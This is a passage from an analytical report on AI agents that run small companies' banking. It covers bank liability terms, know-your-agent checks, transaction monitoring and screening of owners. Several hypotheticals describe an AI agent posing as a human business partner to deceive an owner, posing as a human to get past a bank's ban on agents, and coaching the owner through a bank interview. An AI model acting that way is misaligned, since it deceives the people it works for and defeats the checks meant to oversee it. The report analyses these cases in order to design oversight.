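In November, several banks also rewrote their terms to make customers responsible for what agents do. Wikitree's *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (2026), a Korean news report, describes changes at Citi, PNC and Citizens. It also reports that Bank of America asked customers on 27 October not to share their passwords with AI assistants. Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) lists Bank of America among the banks that have warned customers about liability.

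Citi's new section is the most detailed. If a customer gives an outside agent their login details, Citi treats whatever the agent does as "authorized by You". The same applies if the details leak and somebody else uses them. The customer is also responsible if the agent misunderstands an instruction or exceeds its authority, except where the law provides otherwise. The customer must monitor the agent, and Citi may block it without notice. These terms don't apply to agents that Citi provides.

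JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* sets out the bank's conditions, and Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) summarises its changes, effective 24 November. The table compares the banks' positions and how far they cover a business such as the translation company.

| Bank | What outside agents may do | What the customer answers for | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Nothing in client accounts for now. On any of the bank's systems, an agent must identify itself, label its traffic and leave if asked. | The agent's errors, unintended actions and actions beyond its authority | Probably covered, since the terms refer to the bank's systems in general |
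| Bank of America | Limited access while the bank works out who is liable | Possibly the agent's mistakes, according to the press | Unclear, since the reported limits concern consumer deposits |
| Citi | No logging in and no transactions. Some providers have read-only access. | Everything the agent does, and anything done with leaked login details | Covered for sole proprietors and eligible small businesses |
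| Wells Fargo | The bank may restrict or block certain tools. | Requests made through the tool, which the bank may treat as the customer's own | Probably covered |
| PNC and Citizens | No ban reported | The actions of an agent the customer let in | Unclear |

The entry for JPMorgan is only probable because the rules on agents are in its website terms, while a separate contract, JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), governs Chase Business Online. For Wells Fargo, the evidence is the May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), which covers its online service for businesses. It already made customers responsible for transactions by people they had given access to, including transactions "you did not want or intend".

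The clearest case is Citi, where a business customer accepts responsibility for unauthorised access by employees, associates or third parties using its login details, whether or not an AI agent is involved. If the translation company banks with Citi and qualifies as an eligible small business, its owner can expect little leniency after giving the agent his password.

#### What the banks stand to lose

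The banks have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Albu reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. An agent could move idle cash from a checking account, which pays 0.1 percent on average in the US, to an account paying 3.3 to 5 percent. At 4 percent, the translation company's $40,000 would earn $1,600 a year instead of $40. Apollo, an investment firm, estimates that paying 3 percent on those deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings.

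PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan is also building its own service for moving customers' cash. This suggests that banks object more to other companies' software moving money than to software moving money in general, though the concern about fraud may still be sincere.

#### Whether the restrictions help

A ban on outside agents narrows the gap if it works. The agent can read the balance and prepare a payment, but the owner has to log in and send it. He can't stay entirely passive unless he hires somebody to do this, and then that person sees the payments.

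The ban is hard to enforce because an agent with the owner's password may look like the owner. JPMorgan's requirement that agents identify themselves could help, because the bank would then know that software was using the account, which no identity check records. But as long as JPMorgan bars outside agents from accounts, an agent could get in only by posing as a human. An owner who wants to use an agent openly can move to a firm such as Meow.

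An owner can be held liable even if no one detects the agent, but liability gives him a reason to be careful only if he knows about the new terms. Wells Fargo told customers that they didn't need to do anything and that the new agreement would apply if they kept using the service. If a passive owner hasn't read his email, his agent's next login may count as his acceptance.

American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes a middle course at Robinhood, the investment app. An agent there works from a separate account with strict spending limits, and the customer can switch it off with one tap. The customer also assumes "all risk" for the agent's orders. The spending limits would at least cap a passive owner's losses, which a liability clause alone doesn't do.

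#### How regulators have responded

The legal argument has mostly concerned consumers. Regulation E, a federal rule, limits how much a consumer can lose to an unauthorised electronic transfer. If a bank treats everything an AI agent does as authorised, the customer may lose this protection. Under the official interpretation, according to Wikitree, a consumer who gives someone access is fully liable when that person exceeds their permission, until the consumer tells the bank to stop them. Its examples are people, such as relatives and colleagues. The Consumer Bankers Association likewise argues that the limits on liability may not apply when agents are involved.

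Regulation E doesn't protect business accounts, so the translation company has less protection for the new terms to take away. Under the commercial law that US states have adopted, a business generally bears the loss from an unauthorised transfer if its bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. Citi's customers agree in advance that the bank's procedures are commercially reasonable.

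Albu reports that bank regulators have privately welcomed the October restrictions, and that officials think the law may need clarifying on how customers authorise agents and who is liable when something goes wrong. Regulators seem less comfortable with the November terms. In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that they were examining whether banks were unfairly trying to hold customers liable. Both responses concern who pays for an agent's mistake. Even if regulators settled that question completely, a bank might still not know whether anyone runs the translation company.

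### Where the tools widen the gap and where they narrow it

The clearest way agentic payment tools widen the gap is by letting one inattentive person own more companies. Meow has cut the time needed to form a company and open its account, and Naïve lets one identity check serve for several companies. With both, an owner also deals less often with people who might ask awkward questions. The threshold in the ten-company example adds to the problem, because an owner can check carefully for ten minutes a day and still miss 95 percent of the payments.

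The tools probably narrow the gap for a single company whose owner would otherwise share his password. A bank, a court or a worried relative could use the log to find out what happened, even if the owner never reads it. A deceived owner benefits less, since he may not know there is an agent to limit.

The overall effect depends on how people use these products, and the firms' announcements reveal little about that. Meow advertises "thousands of businesses" as customers but doesn't specify how many let an agent handle money. PYMNTS found in its own research that 37 percent of AI "power users" treat AI as their main tool for managing their finances, but people who use AI this way can still be closely involved in their finances.

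More useful figures would include how many companies each owner has, when the owner last logged in personally, what share of the agents' payments a human approved, and how many owners loosened the default limits. Suppose a firm had 1,000 customers using agents. If 900 of them owned one company and logged in every week, the tools would mostly be helping people run their businesses. If 200 owned at least five companies each and hadn't logged in for three months, at least 1,000 companies would be operating with almost no attention from their owners, all with valid identity documents on file. The firm would also need figures for similar customers without agents, since some owners neglect their companies even without agents.

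Meow and Stripe could probably work out much of this from their own records, because they can distinguish an agent's actions from its owner's. A bank whose customers secretly share their passwords with agents would find it much harder, because its records might attribute the agent's frequent logins to the owner and make the owner look closely involved.

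## Which checks could show that a human decides

A check on whether a human decides would have to distinguish between two translation companies that look identical to a bank. Each has a real owner and an AI agent that does most of the work. One owner chose to expand into legal documents after reading the agent's sales figures, while the other doesn't know that his company now translates them too. Most proposed checks would pass both companies.

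### Knobel's remedies

Andres Knobel argues that the founder of an AI-run company may have no real control over it. In his Tax Justice Network article, he proposes first counting anyone who benefits from such a company, especially financially, as a beneficial owner. Colombia's definition already includes benefits such as the right to dividends. Knobel accepts that a registry might then have to collect information on a company's assets, bank accounts, dividends and other payments, as well as a passport.

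Suppose the translation company makes $30,000 a year before paying $10,000 in "consulting fees" to an account in Lisbon. The share register lists only the owner, but the benefit test would also lead to whoever receives the fees. That could help a deceived owner whose partner is a front for a human fraudster. If there is no fraudster and the money stays in the company, the test leads back to the owner. It adds nothing for a passive owner, who is already on file. Honest firms would face more paperwork and lose some privacy. The registry would also need a cut-off, because freelancers and landlords benefit from a company too.

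Knobel would require a human, perhaps a local resident, to appear in person when a company forms and again when its ownership changes. The second check would stop an AI agent from avoiding the first by buying a ready-made company. In ACAMS Today, he suggests holding the appointment at a police station or a bank. He adds that countries could have a licensed professional confirm that there is a human, since professionals would risk losing their licences. Knobel would suspend remote formation until there is a reliable way to recognise AI-generated video. In the European Union, that would require changing the law, because a directive requires member states to allow online formation of private limited companies.

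For a founder who lives nearby, this takes an afternoon. A foreign founder would have to find a resident willing to accept the liability, and paying someone to do that is close to hiring a nominee. Residence doesn't guarantee much either. A residence test would have excluded the mini-umbrella companies' Filipino directors but not the British directors before them, including the woman who thought she had filled in a survey. If a professional charged $200 per company, confirming a million companies would cost $200 million and establish only that each had a human founder.

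A passive owner passes all of these checks. The appointment might help a deceived owner if the official asked who else was involved, but Knobel's check requires only that a human be present. The repeat check applies to neither owner, because ownership of the company doesn't change.

### Know-your-agent checks

Payment firms and regulators have put more effort into checking which agent is acting, for whom and within what limits. Ayers's *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034* adds a record of who answers for each action and continuous monitoring of the agent's behaviour. Ayers runs Socure, which sells identity checks, but concedes that the scheme depends on ordinary KYC, because an agent's identity is only as trustworthy as that of the person or organisation it represents.

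From such a check, the bank would learn that software operates the passive owner's company account, which is useful, but not whether the owner has thought about the business since January. Having the permission expire every 90 days would help a little, because the owner would have to renew it about four times a year, but he could do that in ten seconds without reading anything.

Loosemore's *Know Your Agent* (2026), a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, warns that the check is "not a detector". A service can verify an agent that presents a signature and a permission, but an agent that works through the customer's own browser may look exactly like the customer. Loosemore therefore also recommends limits on the action, such as a cap or a new "are you sure?" prompt sent to the person.

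This weakness matters most for the deceived owner. If the bank could recognise that the woman in Lisbon is software, it could tell him, and the deception might end. But an agent that poses as a human has no reason to present a certificate showing that it is software.

Several organisations are already trying these checks. PYMNTS's *Hong Kong Tests ‘Know Your Agent’ Controls in Payment Workflows* (2026) reports that Hong Kong has begun testing ways to identify customers' agents. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes pilots by Visa, BILL, Billtrust and J.P. Morgan's Kinexys. If these tests succeed, they will make fraud by unknown agents harder, but they won't reveal a passive owner, whose agent is known and authorised.

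### Proof-of-human tools

Other products try to prove that a real person is behind an account or agent. World ID, from Sam Altman's company Tools for Humanity, is meant to distinguish people from bots online. In March 2026, World and Coinbase launched AgentKit, which The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* describes as an identity layer for "human-backed agents".

The passive owner can prove he is human as easily as he can show a passport. Tests that check whether someone is human would be more useful if the deceived owner asked his partner to take one. An agent acting alone would have to refuse or find a human to pass the test, and a refusal might make the owner suspicious. However, a human fraudster could pass it personally and then let the agent write every message. The owner also has to think of asking, which is difficult when he believes he already knows his partner.

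PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce Pushes ‘Know Your Human’ Into Verification Processes* describes a more ambitious version, which would continuously confirm that the person still controls what they have delegated and that their consent was informed. This is much closer to testing whether a human decides. But the tools it describes, such as payment tokens and device checks, establish that the right person's agent is using the right card, not that the person understood what they agreed to.

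A survey reported in the same article gives a reason to be careful with firms' own assurances. Of the 350 companies surveyed, 96.3 percent were confident they could detect harmful bots, but 58.6 percent reported struggling with fraud fuelled by bots. Trulioo, which sells identity checks, helped produce the survey.

### Tying an agent to a person

Researchers proposed much of this before the payment firms did. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested identifiers that would link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposed giving each running copy of an AI system its own ID, as each aircraft of the same model has, and considered financial transactions one of the best uses. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) added that an ID could link an agent to any sub-agents it uses to split up a harmful task, but warned that people could steal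 IDs.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, set out what an outsider should be able to verify:

- The other party is an AI agent.
- It acts for a specific human.
- That human has given it permission for the action.

The link to the human could be as weak as an email account or as strong as a government-backed digital identity. It could also include a personhood credential, which proves that its holder is a real person.

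*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains how explicit delegation differs from sharing a password. The agent presents an access token that names both the user and the agent, so a bank could count what the owner did himself. If the bank had logged 1,200 actions by the agent since June and none by the owner, it would have a reason to call him. The log wouldn't prove that he makes no decisions, since he might give the agent detailed instructions every morning through an app the bank can't see.

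Large organisations need a more elaborate check. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking each transaction against an organisation's current record of who may do what, using the same record for employees and agents. This would stop an agent from using a permission that a manager has cancelled. It would not show that the owner of the translation company is making decisions, because only he can update the record and he has not thought about it since January.

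GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from the foundation behind a global system of company identity codes, proposes "Agent Mandate Credentials" that would show which organisation an agent works for and what it may do. The paper expects agents to work in groups and sometimes exist only briefly, so the people responsible for them may need to issue and cancel credentials "on the fly". Requiring an outside body to approve each one could be impractical. In such a system, somebody might verify the owner once, and software would handle most of the later steps.

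These designs would help an investigator find out whose agent did what. But they all trace the agent to a verified person or company, and so rely on the original assumption that somebody there is making the decisions.

#### Standards bodies and regulators in 2026

The US standards agency, NIST, has started with agents inside organisations. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how to bind an agent's identity to a human's, and how to limit an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The proposed project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources for now, and a bank would probably see a small company's agent as one of these.

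A 2026 IMF note points out that most payment rules require a bank to be able to trace a payment order to an instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent. When an AI agent pays, there may be only a general permission and no instruction for that payment. The note concludes that the law needs a broader idea of authorisation, based on permissions that outsiders can verify. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* reports that the note also calls for financial bots to have verifiable identities linked to legal entities. These measures would be a sensible way to decide who pays for mistakes, but they would also make it easier for a passive owner to document that everything his agent does is authorised.

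Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans a framework covering AI agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The FCA published interim expectations in November. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that financial firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do, and should consider whether to accept the agent's payments.

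The FCA demands more of financial firms that use AI themselves. They must show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have and what controls those systems need, and their senior managers remain responsible for compliance. These duties come closer to requiring a human decision-maker than anything in the identity rules. They work because the FCA supervises a limited number of firms and can question their managers. Nobody supervises a one-person translation company that way, and supervising every small business this way would be very expensive.

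### What transaction monitoring looks for

Transaction monitoring software produces an alert when a customer's payments differ from what the bank expects or match patterns that often accompany fraud or money laundering. An employee then reviews the alert, and the bank may question the customer or file a report with the authorities.

KPMG's *Your money, their agent* lists warning signs for accounts that AI agents operate, including small transfers just below reporting thresholds, one agent rapidly opening accounts at several institutions, money moving in circles, and access keys appearing in unfamiliar places. These are reasonable signs of a criminal or hijacked agent, but the passive owner's agent shows none of them. It receives payments from law firms, pays two freelancers and renews some software subscriptions.

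An AI agent that pays suppliers at three in the morning might set off KPMG's warning about round-the-clock activity, whether its owner is passive or attentive. Such activity reveals automation but doesn't show whether a person directs it.

Such alerts will also become less useful as agents become common, because lawful agents can quickly produce patterns that fraud systems treat as suspicious (Freshfields, 2026). Freshfields, a law firm, suggests giving those systems more context, such as the agent's identity and the user's original instruction. That works well if the agent buys a car after being told to "buy two office chairs for under $300", but almost any payment fits an instruction like "grow the translation business".

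The owner's absence would be a more promising sign. KPMG hints at this in a warning about new accounts that become very active without "corresponding human signals". A payment firm could look for companies whose owners haven't logged in, changed a limit or refused a request in six months. This would find some passive owners, but it would also flag attentive owners who talk to their agents often and never open the payment firm's website. It would miss a deceived owner who logs in every week to check the balance.

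### Asking the owner

The most direct test would be for someone from the bank to phone the owner once a year, on a number that the agent doesn't control, and ask about three recent events chosen from the account. The caller might ask why the company hired two freelancers in the spring, or why so much of its income now comes from law firms. An attentive owner could probably answer in ten minutes, while a passive owner wouldn't know that the company had hired the freelancers.

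The questions need to be specific, because an owner can sincerely claim to check everything, as one of the mini-umbrella directors did.

However, an AI agent could coach the owner. The night before, it could write him a page of notes explaining why it hired the freelancers. During a phone or video call, it could listen and put the answers on his screen. An in-person interview without devices would prevent live prompting but not preparation, and it would take everyone more time. Asking about randomly chosen events would help, though the agent could still prepare him for the company's main developments.

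The test has some value even if the owner studies for it. He at least learns that his company now translates contracts, and he might object. But he might also forget most of it within a week, and he could explain a decision without having made it.

The interviewer could also ask the owner to open the account, lower the agent's spending cap or suspend its access, and then undo the change. An owner who no longer has the password couldn't do this, even with notes. The test is quick and hard to fake, though it shows only whether the owner could step in, not whether he decides. Owners who fail it would have the weakest claim to still control the company.

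Questions about decisions may achieve little with a deceived owner, because he sincerely repeats what his partner told him. It would be better to ask who else helps run the company and whether he has ever met them. The partner could tell him in advance not to mention her, perhaps claiming that banks make trouble for foreigners. Some owners would obey, but the request might make others suspicious of her for the first time.

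The table compares the main proposals. The costs are rough judgments.

| Check | Who would run it | Cost to an honest firm | Passive owner | Deceived owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting whoever benefits as an owner | Company registry | Continuing reports on payments and assets | Not reached | Reached if a human takes the money |
| Forming the company in person, with a resident | Registry, police station or bank | An afternoon, or much more for a foreign founder | Not reached | Only if the official asks about partners |
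| Professional's confirmation | Lawyer or accountant | A fee | Not reached | Only if the professional asks about partners |
| Repeat check when ownership changes | Registry | Little, unless the firm is sold | Not reached | Not reached |
| Know-your-agent check | Bank, card network or payment firm | Registering the agent and renewing permissions | Shows that he uses an agent | Reached only if the agent identifies itself |
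| Proof-of-human tool | Identity company | A few minutes, and some privacy | Not reached | Could expose the partner, if she has to take the test |
| Transaction monitoring | Bank or payment firm | Occasional questions and delayed payments | Rarely reached | Reached if the payments look criminal |
| Interview and demonstration | Bank or payment firm | Perhaps half an hour a year | Often reached, unless the agent coaches him | Sometimes reached |

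### Screening a million firms

Interviews, even good ones, would also flag some owners who do make the decisions. Some people are nervous on the phone or aren't fluent in the bank's language, and others leave the accounts to a husband or wife.

Suppose 1,000 out of 1,000,000 small firms have owners who do not make the decisions. A test correctly flags 90 percent of those firms and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. That gives 900 correct flags and 49,950 wrong ones, so about 1.8 percent of all flags are correct.

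Most of the test's flags are wrong, even though its error rate is small, because owners who decide outnumber the others by 999 to 1. For half the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag only about one in 1,100 of the owners who decide, and no interview is likely to be that accurate.

If each interview takes an hour of staff time and each flag takes two more hours to investigate, the programme needs about 1.1 million staff hours a year, or more than 1,200 for each owner it correctly identifies. A bank with 50,000 flags and little time may close some accounts rather than investigate, which might harm honest firms more than the half-hour interview does.

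Nobody knows whether 1,000 is close to the real number. If 100,000 of the million owners didn't make the decisions, the same test would find 90,000 of them and wrongly flag 45,000 others, so two-thirds of its flags would be correct. When everyone is screened, the share of correct flags rises as passive ownership becomes more common, but a bank would then have to decide what to do about 90,000 mostly lawful businesses.

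Checking only firms that meet some trigger works better while passive owners are rare. Suppose the triggers select 20,000 firms, including 400 of the 1,000 whose owners don't decide. The test correctly flags 360 of those and wrongly flags 980 other firms, so more than a quarter of the flags are right. Assuming the same staff times, each correct finding takes about 63 staff hours. However, the programme misses 640 passive owners, 600 of them because nobody interviewed them.

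This may be acceptable if the triggers are chosen according to the possible harm. Payroll is a good trigger because employees suffer quickly when nobody notices that an agent has stopped following its own rules. Size is another, and payment firms already ask for more information once an account has processed a certain amount. A risk trigger could cover companies that hold clients' deposits, change their line of business or replace the owner's contact details with ones the agent controls.

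A size trigger should count all of an owner's companies together. Otherwise, an owner with ten companies that each make $100,000 a year in sales would avoid a $500,000 threshold despite $1 million in total sales. However, a single bank might not see all ten companies.

The translation company would probably meet none of these triggers in its first year, except perhaps by moving into legal documents. If the only harm is that the agent loses the owner's savings, it may well be right to leave the company alone. But a small company can still do serious harm, for example by leaking a client's contracts, and triggers based on payroll or size would miss that risk.

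### Disclosure without a ban

A more basic objection to these checks is that absentee ownership is lawful and common. If banks treated owners who don't make decisions as suspicious, they would trouble many people who have done nothing wrong, such as restaurant owners who live abroad and investors who never intend to run the companies they buy.

A bank worried about AI-run businesses needs to know whether any human makes the decisions, so part of the solution is for the interviewer to accept an explanation from whoever made them. A restaurant owner, for example, may not know why the restaurant changed its supplier, but her manager can explain it.

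The law could also require companies to disclose AI management without banning it. Companies could answer a question such as "Can software agree to contracts, set prices or make payments for this company without a person approving each one?" when they open an account and once a year after that. A company that answered yes would name the software's supplier, the person who can switch it off, and a phone number and address that the software doesn't control. This would take an honest firm a few minutes.

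Asking owners to disclose an AI agent wouldn't show who decides, because many attentive owners would also answer yes. The bank could use the answers to choose which customers to question, and a yes could itself trigger an interview. A passive owner would also have to disclose the agent or make a false statement, which a bank or prosecutor could act on.

The deceived owner would answer no in good faith. A second question, asking whether he has met everyone who helps run the company, might help him more than any technical check, because he would have to think about the answer.

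Disclosure could fail if owners had too much to lose by answering honestly. An owner whose bank bars outside agents would be admitting to breaking its rules by ticking "yes", so he would be tempted to tick "no". Regulators would have to let banks accept a "yes" without treating the customer as a criminal risk. The question would also need careful wording, because a shop with automatic discounts already uses software that sets prices. A passive owner may also leave the annual form to the agent, although the agent would have the information to answer it correctly.

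Existing duties to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system are a partial model, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that agent IDs could become part of them. Those duties protect the person talking to the AI, whereas the duty considered here would inform a bank or registry about the company as a whole. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests using identifiers to publish statistics, which would also be useful here. A yearly count of companies that let software commit them to contracts or payments wouldn't show how many of their owners had stopped deciding. Interviews with a random sample of those owners could, and the resulting estimate would replace the invented 1,000 in the screening calculation.
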